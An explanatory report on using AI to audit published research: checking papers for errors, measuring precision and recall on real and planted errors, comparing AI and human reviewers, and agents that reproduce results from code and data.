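# AI review of existing research and how far it could speed up science and AI development

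## What it means for AI to review published research

AI review of published research means using artificial intelligence to examine scientific work that is already public. Existing tools check papers for errors, rerun their calculations, search and summarise the literature, and connect findings from separate fields. Nearly all of them use large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text to read and write language. Some are agents, which are LLMs that carry out many steps by themselves, such as searching a database, running a program and checking the output. If AI could remove errors and recover results that researchers have overlooked, science might become more reliable and later work might go faster, including work on AI itself.

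### Four operations

An AI can check a paper from its text alone, usually a PDF with formulas, tables and figures. It lists suspected errors, giving the location and reason for each and sometimes a correction. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) describe a checker they built on OpenAI's GPT-5. They restricted it to mistakes with a clear right or wrong answer, such as a false step in a proof or a claim that contradicts the paper's own results. One LLM lists possible errors, and another removes false alarms. Today people do this work largely by hand. Researchers post doubts on the public comment site PubPeer, Retraction Watch tracks withdrawn papers, and journals print corrections. Software already helps with narrow parts of the job. In *AI will soon be able to audit all published research*, Kaurov and Oreskes mention services that scan millions of figures for duplication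 and manipulation, and programs that detect the garbled wording typical of paper mills, businesses that sell quick publication to academics.

Rerunning a paper's own code on its own data to get its result again is called reproduction. A person who does this downloads the files, installs the right versions of the software, guesses at settings that the paper leaves out, and compares the new numbers with the printed ones. Replication tests the paper's claim with new data or a new experiment. Suppose that a paper describes a training method that raises a model's accuracy from 80% to 84%. Someone who runs the paper's code on its data and gets 84% has reproduced the result, and someone who tries the method on a new dataset and again sees a gain of about four points has replicated it. A faulty result can reproduce perfectly, since a bug in the code may yield the same false number on every run, and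 a sound result can fail to reproduce because the authors lost a file.

Finding and summarising papers starts with a question, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure, and ends with the relevant papers and an account of what they show together. The most demanding form is the systematic review, which involves a search for all studies on a question by a stated method. Human reviewers set the search terms and inclusion rules in advance, screen the titles and abstracts that the databases return, read the remaining papers, extract the numbers and combine them statistically. Most scientific reading is less systematic and relies on a few searches and colleagues' recommendations.

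Connecting papers, which researchers call literature-based discovery, means combining two or more bodies of literature to produce a new hypothesis. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, recounts the classic case, which the information scientist Don Swanson published in 1986. Swanson combined evidence on fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of the circulation in the fingers and toes, although no publication had connected fish oil to the syndrome directly. In this pattern, some papers link A to B and others link B to C, but nobody has yet asked whether A is linked to C. Today, a person usually needs to have read both bodies of literature to make such a connection.

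### Refereeing and new research

When people talk about AI reviewing papers, they often mean refereeing, in which experts judge a new manuscript before a journal or conference accepts it. ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations), a major machine learning conference, states in its 2027 submission policies that refereeing is chiefly meant to pick out the findings that deserve broad attention. It is also meant to give authors a reason to improve their work, tell outsiders what is credible, and help institutions distribute jobs and grants. Referees judge correctness, which the organisers call mostly objective though laborious to verify, and significance, which they call entirely subjective. Checking and rerunning published papers is almost entirely about correctness.

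AI is also used in peer review. In July 2026, the journal TMLR (Transactions on Machine Learning Research) announced an experiment in which every submission receives one AI-generated review, limited to soundness, alongside the usual human reviews. Google's Paper Assistant Tool gives authors private feedback on a manuscript before review, and referees never see that feedback (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026, *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*).

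Much of the same software could review published papers, but people have less reason to act on its output. An author about to submit a paper has every reason to act on a flagged error. Andreas and colleagues report that after the Google tool was used at ICML, another machine learning conference, 31% of responding authors with experimental results said its feedback had prompted them to run new experiments. Google staff co-wrote that account, and the respondents were self-selected. When the flagged error is in a paper from 2019, its authors have moved on, no decision is pending, and a correction earns them little. Bianchi and colleagues observe that most research on LLM reviewers also deals with new submissions, and that few people had tried to audit the published record.

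Reviewing existing research is different from running new research. King distinguishes assistants, which support particular tasks under close human direction, from agentic systems, which plan and carry out computational research in many steps. He also describes self-driving laboratories, which choose and run physical experiments within a defined domain, and "AI Scientists", which combine hypothesis, experiment and revision of theory in a single system. His first example of an AI Scientist is Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, ran experiments to decide between them and revised their probabilities. Reviewing existing work needs no laboratory, and assistants and agentic systems cover nearly all of it. The distinction between review and new research is not always clear. Replicating a machine learning paper means running a new experiment, even if only on a computer, and a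 connection between two literatures remains a guess until someone tests it.

### Why the literature outgrows its readers

Bianchi and colleagues count 1,013 submissions to ICLR in 2018 and 19,619 in 2026, a doubling about every 22 months. ICLR (2026), which counts only valid submissions in the right format, reports 19,525 for 2026, of which the conference accepted 5,355. Someone who read ten of the accepted papers every day would need about a year and a half to finish them.

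The next round appears to have been far larger. Hiemstra (2026) gave an unofficial figure of 60,000 submissions for the 2027 conference and shared a screenshot of a post by the machine learning researcher Denny Zhou, who wrote that they outnumbered those of all earlier years combined. If the figure is right, submissions roughly tripled in a year, even though the organisers had capped authors at 20 papers each and teams of newcomers at one.

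Other parts of science show the same trend. arXiv is a repository where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review. Its monthly submissions doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. These single-month figures overstate the trend somewhat, since submissions for January to September rose 30% over the year before, according to Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026), a Spanish news report. Even so, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard concedes in RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*, a Polish report, that nobody can go through all of each day's new papers without AI tools anymore.

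These are counts of papers, and knowledge does not grow in proportion to them. The ICLR organisers complain that people now use AI to generate "paper-shaped objects" without being able to verify the claims in them, though the organisers add that much of the growth came before AI tools were good enough to matter. The pattern also differs between fields. In *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) estimates that between a quarter and a half of economics working papers contained AI writing by the summer of 2026, but he finds that growth was uneven across outlets and that submissions rose less dramatically. Even a worthless paper takes up time, because someone has to look at it before putting it aside.

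As knowledge accumulates, newcomers to a field also have more to learn before they can add to it. Benjamin Jones (2008) built an economic theory on this in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*. Knowledge can't be handed over in a day as a machine can, because each person starts with almost none and absorbs it at a limited rate. Innovators can train for longer, which leaves them fewer years to invent, or specialise more narrowly, which makes them dependent on teams. Both responses reduce what one person can contribute, so an economy has to keep adding researchers just to sustain its rate of growth.

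Jones found signs of both responses in American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. The average team grew from 1.73 inventors to 2.33, and inventors working alone became less likely to switch fields between consecutive patents. Fields with more prior knowledge had larger teams and greater specialisation, but the age at first invention hardly differed from field to field. Jones suggests that people choose careers partly by how much training they require, which evens out the years of study across fields, so people in fields with more to learn specialise more narrowly instead of studying longer. The age figures need some caution because Jones could match birth dates to only about 56,000 of some 224,000 inventors, and those he matched are not a random sample.

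The essay *against the burden of knowledge* criticizes the theory, noting that research may yield less for other reasons, such as wasteful scientific institutions or growing barriers between an idea and a finished product. Part of the dispute is whether newcomers can skip an old theory once a new one replaces it. A commenter on the essay replies that physicists still study Newton's mechanics after Einstein, and that whoever develops a new model must master the current one to show why the new one is better. This reply seems right for people at the frontier, who are the subject of Jones's argument.

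If Jones is right, a tool that reads across fields could replace some of the training scientists need, but probably not all of it, because a scientist who cannot follow a proof cannot tell whether an AI system has found a real error in it.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a tool finds errors. Precision is the share of flagged passages that really contain errors, and recall is the share of all the errors present that the tool flags. If a paper has ten errors and a checker flags eight passages, six of them correctly, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. A looser setting that flags 40 passages and catches nine of the errors raises recall to 90% but lowers precision to 22.5%. Someone checking the output then has to reject 31 false alarms instead of two to find three more errors.

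Experts can measure precision by checking whether each flag marks a real error. Recall is harder to measure, since nobody has a complete list of the errors in a real paper. Researchers get round this by planting errors in a paper and counting how many the checker flags. Bianchi and colleagues tested their checker with 90 errors planted in copies of five papers that members of their team had co-written. A weakness is that invented mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than those that authors make by accident.

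The same measures apply to a literature search, with relevant papers taking the place of real errors. A systematic review needs high recall, because missing studies can bias the pooled result. A scientist who wants one good idea for the next experiment can tolerate low recall and cares more about precision.

### From a finding to faster research

For any of the four operations to speed up science, a chain of five links has to hold:

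1. A problem or a lost result exists.
2. AI finds it.
3. Someone verifies it.
4. Someone acts on it, for instance by correcting the paper, abandoning a mistaken line of work or testing the forgotten idea.
5. The action speeds up later work.

A break at any link removes the gain, however strong the others are.

Published papers certainly contain errors. Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged at least one in 99% of the 2,500 papers it read, though most were minor. It is less clear whether these errors slow other researchers down. Kaurov and Oreskes point out that much published work gets few or no citations, and a mistake in such a paper misleads almost nobody. Some writers suppose there is also an "innovation overhang", a reserve of useful published ideas that nobody has tested or used, but it is disputed whether a large stock of such lost results exists.

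Verification takes human time. When ICLR screened its 2026 submissions for references to publications that do not exist, its software also flagged many valid references, including foreign papers whose titles the authors had translated into English. At least three people therefore looked at every paper with a flagged reference before the conference rejected any. The process worked up to that point because the organisers had both the staff to check the flagged references and the power to reject papers.

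Published papers rarely come under any such authority. Kaurov and Oreskes investigated a widely cited safety review of the herbicide glyphosate, which court documents had revealed was ghostwritten by employees of Monsanto, the company behind the product. Although this was public and well documented, the review continued to be cited and to shape policy documents and Wikipedia pages.

When someone acts on a review, the gain is the difference between what happens and what would have happened anyway. For example, correcting an error that a rival laboratory would have caught next month saves at most a month.

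A hypothetical example shows how losses accumulate between finding an error and saving researchers time. Suppose 100 published errors are serious enough to matter. AI finds 60 of them, people verify 30 of those, someone acts on six, and three of those actions save other researchers time. If the rates at later steps stayed the same, finding all 100 errors would raise the number of useful actions from three to five, while acting on all 30 verified errors would raise it to 15. The estimate of five assumes that experts have time to verify 50 errors. If they can verify only 30, finding all 100 still leads to three useful actions, unless the tool also makes each verification quicker or puts the most important errors first.

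## Finding errors by reading papers

Bianchi and colleagues ran their checker on 2,500 machine learning papers that had already passed peer review, then verified a sample of its output by hand. They describe the process in enough detail for a reader to trace a mistake from the PDF to a proposed correction.

### From the PDF to a correction

Software first converts the PDF to text, and GPT-5 searches the text for mistakes. In a second pass, GPT-5 removes false alarms and labels some of the remaining mistakes as substantive. The team defined a substantive mistake as one that could change some of the results, alter their interpretation, or confuse a typical reader in a way that is not obvious. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, sorts the mistakes into four categories: mathematics, text, tables and figures, and cross-references. Finally, GPT-5 writes a correction where it can do so safely and otherwise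 returns "No immediate fix". The process costs less than $0.50 per paper.

Some of the confirmed mistakes are trivial. A robotics paper gave the number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. Others concern facts outside the paper. A 2018 paper said a dataset had 30 million pairs, when it has about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so GPT-5 must have learned the true size in training.

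The most damaging example comes from a 2020 paper on optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system towards a goal. The paper compares two ways of choosing an action: a fixed rule that always picks the same action in a given situation, and a random choice spread evenly over a continuous range. Its proof needs an upper limit on the ratio between the two probabilities, but that ratio does not exist, because the fixed rule puts all its probability on one point and the random choice gives any single point a probability of zero. The mistake invalidates three of the paper's four main theoretical results.

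The sample contained 1,600 papers from ICLR, 500 from NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and 400 from TMLR. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and 54% of the flags concerned mathematics. It marked at least one mistake as substantive in 23.8% of the ICLR papers, 30.8% of the NeurIPS papers and 36.0% of the TMLR papers.

Newer papers had more flags. At NeurIPS the average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, at ICLR from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025, and at TMLR from 5.0 in 2022–2023 to 5.5 in 2025. Longer files could explain part of this, since NeurIPS only began to require appendices in the main PDF in 2024–2025, but the number still went up when the team repeated the NeurIPS count on the first ten pages of each paper. GPT-5 could also be misreading newer papers more often, perhaps because their notation is denser, which would increase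 flags without any increase in errors. The hand-checked sample is too small to rule this out year by year.

### How often the checker is right

To measure precision, the team randomly sampled 60 papers in which the checker had flagged at least one substantive mistake. They checked all 316 flags in these papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). The false alarms typically came from unusual notation or from the conversion to text. In one paper, the conversion lost a square-root sign, so a correct formula looked wrong. In another, GPT-5 misread an algorithm's indentation and attached an "else" to the wrong condition. Reading documents more accurately should remove many of these false alarms.

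The checker was less reliable at judging how serious mistakes were. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the human reviewers rated 86 as substantive and the checker rated 76, but only 62 were on both lists. The checker rated 24 of the reviewers' substantive mistakes as minor and 14 of their minor mistakes as substantive. The human reviewers also disagreed among themselves, and the team advises caution with all counts of substantive mistakes.

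To measure recall, the team made three altered copies of each of its five test papers, planted six errors in each copy, and ran the checker three times on every copy. The checker found 60% of the errors on average. Recall was highest in mathematics (66.7%) and lowest in cross-references (53.8%), which is surprising because a wrong equation number seems easy for software to catch.

The checker proposed fixes for 207 of the 240 confirmed mistakes, and reviewers accepted 157 of the fixes as correct. That is 75.8% of the proposed fixes, the figure given in the paper's abstract, and 65% of all the confirmed mistakes. Where the checker offered no fix, the problem usually involved a contradiction that was hard to resolve or would have required rewriting much of the paper being checked.

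These figures allow a rough estimate of how many errors the papers really contain:

real errors per paper ≈ flags per paper × precision ÷ recall

The checker raised 4.66 flags per paper with a precision of 0.832, so it found about 3.9 real errors per paper. If that is 60% of the errors present, each paper has about 6.5 on average.

All three inputs are uncertain. The precision figure comes only from papers with a substantive flag, which averaged 5.3 flags each, and precision may differ in papers where the checker found only small slips. The people who judged the flags had also built the tool. The recall figure comes from planted errors, and recall on real errors may be lower. The uncertainty about recall matters most, because lowering recall to 35% would raise the estimate from 6.5 to about 11, while lowering precision to 70% would reduce it to 5.4.

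### Errors that led to a correction or retraction

A direct way to measure recall on real errors is to test whether an AI finds mistakes that authors have admitted in their papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) did this with a benchmark called SPOT, drawn from about 14,000 papers withdrawn from arXiv and from comments on PubPeer. The benchmark includes only papers published from 2024 onwards, to make it less likely that the models had seen them in training. It also includes only errors that are visible in the paper itself and that the original authors acknowledged. This left 83 papers with 91 errors, of which 59 led to published corrections and 32 to retractions.

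Ten models each read every paper eight times. OpenAI's o3 did best, finding an average of 21.1% of the errors with a precision of 6.1%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found 10.1%, and Meta's open model Llama 4 Maverick found 0.9%. Results also varied between runs. The chance of o3 finding a given error was 18.4% in one run and 37.8% in at least one of four runs, so a single reading missed many of the errors o3 could find.

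Results depended heavily on the type of error. Within four runs, o3 found 62.6% of the faulty equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures. GPT-4.1, an older kind of model that answers without a long chain of reasoning, found 44.4% of the duplicated figures and less than 5% of the faulty equations. A model with a low overall score can therefore still be useful for finding some types of error. In a single run, o3 found an average of 34.6% of the 48 errors that a reader can detect without looking at figures.

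The 6.1% precision is an underestimate, because Son and colleagues counted every flag as false unless it matched one of the 91 admitted errors. They argue from case studies that their papers are very unlikely to contain other genuine mistakes, but the hand-checked flags from machine learning papers suggest otherwise. If SPOT's papers had 6.5 errors each, a perfect checker would report about 540 errors, and only 91 would count as correct, for a precision of 17%. SPOT covers many other fields, so its papers may average more or fewer errors than that, but any admitted error is probably only one of several in its paper.

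Zhang and Abernethy (2025) also tested models from that period on papers withdrawn from arXiv, and o3 again performed best. Both tests used models that companies have since replaced several times, so neither shows how many admitted errors a late-2026 model would find.

### Errors planted on purpose

Researchers can plant errors in papers that are too new for any model to have seen. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) is an early benchmark of this kind that tests whether LLMs can identify an error and locate it in the paper. It covers only machine learning, but tests from 2026 extend the method to other fields and use newer models.

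In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. His first set was useless because the models found nearly all of the errors, so he made them subtler, often by deleting text. In one paper, he removed a statistical transformation that the analysis required, and in another, the sentence explaining how the authors had calculated their main measure.

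The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, found 71 of the final 100 errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 60, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 42, and Reviewer3, a commercial reviewing tool, found 30. Since Litvak had adjusted the errors until the models stopped finding them all, GPT-5.5's score reflects the difficulty he chose as well as the model's ability. He notes that nobody checked all 100 errors by hand, and that another LLM decided whether a comment matched a planted error. Small gaps between systems mean little in a sample of this size.

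Combining systems helped a great deal. The general-purpose models together found 91 errors, and adding the two commercial tools raised the total to 93. Running the same model three times added nothing, unlike o3's repeated runs on SPOT, so the gain came from using models that miss different errors. Refine.ink, the other commercial tool, found 57 errors at about $50 per paper, compared with $0.30 for GPT-5.5, but it found more of the errors missed by the best single model than any other system did.

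High recall came with many comments to check. GPT-5.5 made 512 on the ten papers, or 51 per paper, and only a minority can have concerned planted errors. Litvak did not check the rest. Some must have been correct, since the original papers had faults of their own, but he reports that in his experience LLMs also invent errors or argue for them illogically. The eleven configurations whose scores he lists made 3,641 comments in total, or more than 360 per paper, including duplicates. Someone who pooled their output to reach 93 errors would need to sort through all of these comments.

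All seven errors that no system found were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements about preregistration, which means publicly recording an analysis plan before collecting data. He had also deleted the authors' assurance that they had reported every measure, experimental condition and excluded participant. A careful referee would ask about the missing statements, because without them a reader cannot tell whether the authors tried many analyses and published only the one that worked.

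LLMs had similar trouble with medical trials. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) tested whether models could tell which items of a standard reporting guideline a trial report satisfied. The models did well on items that authors had reported properly but could not reliably detect missing items or flawed methods. To detect an omission, a reader has to know what the report should contain. This failure is serious in a tool for screening trials, because missing information is often the main sign of a poor trial.

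### Models, prompts and tools

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test of twelve systems. They took 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, all newer than the models' training data. An LLM inserted errors of four types. Citation errors misrepresented a cited paper, numerical errors made numbers disagree, mathematical errors included flipped signs and impossible units, and general errors covered other defects, such as a contradiction between the abstract and the body. Each type came in subtle, clear and blatant versions. The 357 errors were spread across copies of the papers, four to a copy, and every system also reviewed a clean copy of each paper so that the team could count false alarms.

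Six of the systems paired a single LLM with a prompt, using three models and two prompts. One prompt was a one-sentence request for a referee report, and the other was 978 lines of detailed instructions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, received the same two prompts and could also run programs and download papers. Three other systems were reviewers that others had built and already made public. The team built the last system, Skepthical, which uses models from three companies, downloads the cited papers, checks equations with computer algebra and tests numerical claims with Python code.

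The table gives the percentage of planted errors that seven of the systems found, first in astrophysics and then in machine learning.

| System and prompt | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 4 / 0 | 13 / 4 | 2 / 11 | 27 / 29 | 12 / 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 9 / 13 | 56 / 56 | 33 / 40 | 49 / 67 | 37 / 44 |
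| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 22 / 29 | 80 / 80 | 74 / 78 | 67 / 69 | 61 / 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed | 21 / 58 | 79 / 84 | 55 / 78 | 58 / 69 | 53 / 72 |
| GPT-5.5, detailed | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 |
| Claude Code, detailed | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61 / 73 |
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 |

With the same short prompt, the best and worst models were about 50 percentage points apart. Someone who tried only Gemini 3.1 Pro with a one-sentence request might have concluded that AI cannot check papers. The detailed prompt helped the weaker models most. In the astrophysics test, Claude Code wrote and ran 21 multi-line Python scripts when given the detailed prompt. With the short prompt it had the same tools but wrote none, and it found about half as many errors.

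Claude Code could have downloaded the papers cited by the astrophysics preprints but never did, even with detailed instructions. Skepthical, which has to download them, found 47% of the citation errors in those preprints, while no other system found more than 27%. This advantage disappeared in machine learning. The models seem to know that literature well enough to spot many false citations from memory, and more of the planted errors were obvious, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper.

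A more elaborate system otherwise had a modest advantage. With a shorter version of the detailed prompt, GPT-5.5 alone reached 69% in astrophysics and 76% in machine learning, within two points of Skepthical in both fields. OpenReviewer-8B, a small open model trained on about 79,000 machine learning conference reviews, found fewer than 2% of the errors even in that field, so learning to produce text that resembles a review evidently did not teach it to find mistakes.

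On clean papers, most systems had a false-alarm rate below 10%. Large models did worst when given the detailed prompt on machine learning papers, with rates between 11.5% and 22.7%. But the measure is lenient, because an LLM first selected only the clear claims from each review, and the team did not count ambiguous claims as false.

The systems were weakest at mathematics. Across the stronger systems, 30% of mathematical flags in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning were false. These rates are hard to reconcile with the sample that Bianchi and colleagues checked by hand, where only 17% of all flags were false. If mathematics made up 54% of that sample, as it did of their flags overall, then at most 31% of the mathematical flags were false, even if every false flag was mathematical. The two teams judged flags differently. Bianchi's team members read the mathematics themselves, while Zubeldia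 and colleagues used Skepthical's own mathematics module, which may reject correct objections that it cannot express in computer algebra. Mathematicians would have to judge both sets of flags to resolve the discrepancy.

### Why planted errors may be easier than real ones

The best systems of 2026 found about 70% to 80% of planted errors, while o3 found 21% of the real errors in SPOT. Improvements in the models between these tests must explain some of the gap. SPOT also contains many duplicated images, which the later tests leave out. But there are good reasons to think planted errors are easier to find even for the same model.

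A planted error usually contradicts the text around it. If someone changes an accuracy of 84% to 48% in a table, the abstract still gives 84%, and a reader can spot the contradiction without understanding the experiment. When authors miscalculate the accuracy themselves, they copy the wrong number into the abstract, the figure and the conclusion, so the paper is consistent. To find that mistake, a reader has to redo the calculation or know what the answer should have been.

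Authors and referees have usually removed many of the obvious mistakes from a paper before it is published, so the errors that remain are, on average, harder to find. Planted errors have not been filtered this way. When an LLM plants them, as in the audit of twelve systems, it may also favour the sort of error that LLMs are good at recognising.

Litvak's deletions, by contrast, were harder to find than most ordinary mistakes. The confirmed mistakes in machine learning papers show that LLMs can catch real errors that referees let through, but they don't show how many others the checker missed.

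Litvak considers a correction for the unknown mix of real errors. If a system finds only 10% of the planted errors of some type, the correction assumes that real papers contain ten times as many errors of that type as the system flags. Applying this separately to Bianchi's four categories gives 6.3 real errors per paper, close to the 6.5 from the simple formula, so the mix of those categories makes little difference. As Litvak recognises, the method fails for errors that no system ever finds. A missing preregistration statement, for example, produces no flags, and multiplying zero flags gives an estimate of zero.

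### Comparisons with human reviewers

An AI checker that misses a third of the errors in a paper could still do better than human reviewers. In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California posted a preprint comparing 15 LLMs with human reviewers on medical trials. The human results come from a 2008 study by Sara Schroter and colleagues, in which 607 reviewers assessed three papers without knowing that the researchers had inserted methodological errors, such as a faulty procedure for assigning patients to treatments. The reviewers found about 27% of the errors. The LLMs found between 53% and 96%, with Claude Opus 5.5 at the top, according to a Polish news report, Geekweek Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* The models' average time per paper ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes.

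The 2008 papers are old enough that they may have been in the models' training data, so Rust's team added a second set of 58 randomised trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error. Claude Opus 5.5 found 99% of the errors in these, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the result. Гоменюк (2026), in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, a Russian news report, adds that two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, scored the reviews. They used a fixed answer key and were not told which system had written each review. Both come from Anthropic, which also makes the winning model, so a check by human judges or another company's model would make the ranking more convincing.

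Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and one of the developers of FLAWS, objects that people stop looking once they find a fatal flaw, Geekweek Interia reports. A referee who discovers that a trial's randomisation failed already has grounds to reject the paper and gains nothing by listing nine more problems. A referee who reports three of a paper's ten serious errors scores 30% but may still have made the right decision. If Shah is right, the 27% figure reflects what referees choose to write down, and they might find far more if asked for a complete list.

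This objection weakens the claim that LLMs are better at spotting errors, but it does less to weaken the claim that they are more useful, at least to authors and readers who want to know about every problem. To compare decisions, one would need to know how often each reviewer found at least one fatal flaw, and how the two groups compare on papers with only one error.

A larger gap is that Гоменюк does not count false alarms for either people or models. Such a count is especially important here because the 14 types of error include standard objections to a trial, such as faulty randomisation, biased allocation and missing ethical approval. A model that raised all of them against every paper would score very well against a fixed answer key but be of little use to an editor. The score of 96% shows that Claude Opus 5.5 rarely overlooks these problems when they are present, but does not measure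 how often it reports them when they are absent. Гоменюк also points out that a mistake in the paper need not mean that the study was flawed, and recommends treating the models like a spellchecker for authors.

The result is still a large change from November 2025, when the CONSORT test found that models were unreliable at detecting missing items and flawed methods in trial reports. Newer models may have overcome the problem, or Rust's errors may have been easier to spot. Telling which is true would require testing the same models on the same trials.

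A second comparison from autumn 2026 looked at the overall quality of human and AI reviews. Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University collected 134 human reviews of 124 papers from a service that pays academics to comment on drafts before submission. They then had Anthropic's Claude Opus review the same papers. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports that GPT-5.5 compared each pair and preferred the AI review every time. Three former journal editors judged ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review in 87% of cases. The AI reviews also received higher average ratings in all seven areas assessed, including methods and theory. King said he and Worthington had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing.

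The evidence from human judges is thin. If all three editors judged all ten pairs, 87% corresponds to 26 of 30 verdicts, on only ten papers. More importantly, the judges rated the quality of the reviews, which is not the same as checking whether each criticism was true. A long, fluent review with two invented errors could beat a short one with none. In *The Machine Starts*, Musgrave calls the paper provocative but overclaimed and argues that it does not establish its main conclusion. He had also put it through Claude Opus 5.5, whose review agreed with his criticisms and extended them. This fits King and Worthington's case, since a sceptic found the AI's review useful, but it is weak evidence because it is a single case and the review agreed with him.

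The two authors also see a risk in their own result. A field could become more uniform if everyone revises papers on the advice of the same few models, because LLMs tend towards conventional and majority views. That risk is smaller when LLMs point out a wrong sum or a broken proof, where there is a correct answer, than when they advise on which theory deserves attention.

### Errors that no single paper reveals

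Some mistakes cannot be found by reading one paper, because the paper is internally consistent but wrong about the world. Sebastian Pios, a theoretical chemist at Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, found several such mistakes while using an AI model to predict the boiling points of molecules. Some predictions kept disagreeing with a reference database that chemists have used for more than 75 years, according to Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*. Pios assumed that the model was wrong, but when he checked the original literature, he found that the mistakes were in the database.

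His model also led him to a typing error in an older paper and to inaccurate measurements from about a century ago that later reference works had copied. Unlike a checker that reads text, the model has learned the general relation between a molecule's structure and its boiling point. It predicts a boiling point for each substance, and a recorded value far from the prediction is worth checking. The gap alone does not show whether the prediction or the recorded value is wrong, because an unusual molecule can produce the same gap as a misprint. Pios had to consult the sources to tell them apart.

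Such checks only work where many comparable measurements follow a pattern that a model can learn, as with boiling points but not the result of a single psychology experiment. They can catch errors with wide influence. Chemists use boiling points to identify substances and plan distillation, as Inc. Russia notes, so a wrong value in a reference work can mislead people who have never seen the paper it came from.

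## Checking results by running the code and data again

Reviewers can find some problems in a paper, such as a wrong number repeated consistently, only by reading or running its code.

SAI Labs, a company that Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago co-founded, found two such cases in July 2026 when its agents went through papers from ICML. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes both. One paper reports that its method trains only 0.77% of a base model's parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. In the released model, the share was 6.31%, about eight times as much. The other paper has a table of reliability scores from a judge model, an LLM that grades the output of other models, but the public code contains neither the judge model nor any script that could produce the table. A reader with only the two PDFs could not have found either problem.

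### Comparing a paper with its code

An agent can catch some of these problems by reading the code alongside the paper, without rerunning every experiment. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues tried this on 100 randomly chosen experimental papers in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. Their system, AuditOwl, looks for the code behind each claim, then tries in a second pass to refute every problem it raised in the first. For about half of its findings, it also writes a program that tests the finding directly.

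AuditOwl found code for 87 of the papers and reported 609 discrepancies, 388 of which it rated high or medium severity. Most were gaps in the code or differences between the method in the paper and the method in the code. It found code for all the traced results in only 8% of the papers.

Eleven machine learning researchers judged 120 of AuditOwl's findings and called 1.7% incorrect and another 8.3% trivial. Bianchi and colleagues measured 17% false alarms for their PDF checker. AuditOwl may do better because each finding points to specific lines of code that a person can look up. The test does not show how many discrepancies AuditOwl missed, and some of those it found may not matter. For example, a missing plotting script does not change the numbers.

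### From a claim to a verdict

A full rerun takes more steps. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a guide for coding agents from a company that hosts open models and datasets, sets them out in detail. The agent begins by listing the paper's major claims and gives each one its own page in a public logbook. A claim has to be specific enough to fail. Nobody can test "our method is robust" as it stands, but "our method reaches an F1 score of 0.843 on this dataset" either holds or does not. (F1 combines precision and recall in one number.)

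The agent then downloads the code, the data and any trained models, and rebuilds the environment by installing versions of the software libraries that work with the code. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) points out that one social science project may mix several programming languages and data formats. If the authors released no code, Hugging Face asks the agent to write its own from the paper's description. This is closer to replication than to reproduction, because a different program does the calculation.

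A small trial run exposes crashes before the agent pays to run the full experiment on rented hardware. When the code fails, the agent reads the error message, changes the program and tries again. The system in *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) also feeds mismatches with the published numbers back to the model, which helps it find a forgotten filter or a misread variable. But an agent that keeps adjusting its analysis until it matches the published number may get that number for the wrong reason.

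The agent needs a tolerance for differences between its results and the published ones. Hugging Face gives the example of a rerun that scores 0.841 against a published 0.843, which it treats as within noise. Training usually starts from random values, so two runs of the same code rarely agree exactly. Suppose the F1 score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.004. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 0.004 × √2, or about 0.006, and roughly 95% of such differences are smaller than 0.011. A gap of 0.002 is therefore within normal variation. But if the paper claims that its method beats a rival by 0.003, a single rerun cannot confirm or refute that, and the agent has to run both methods many times.

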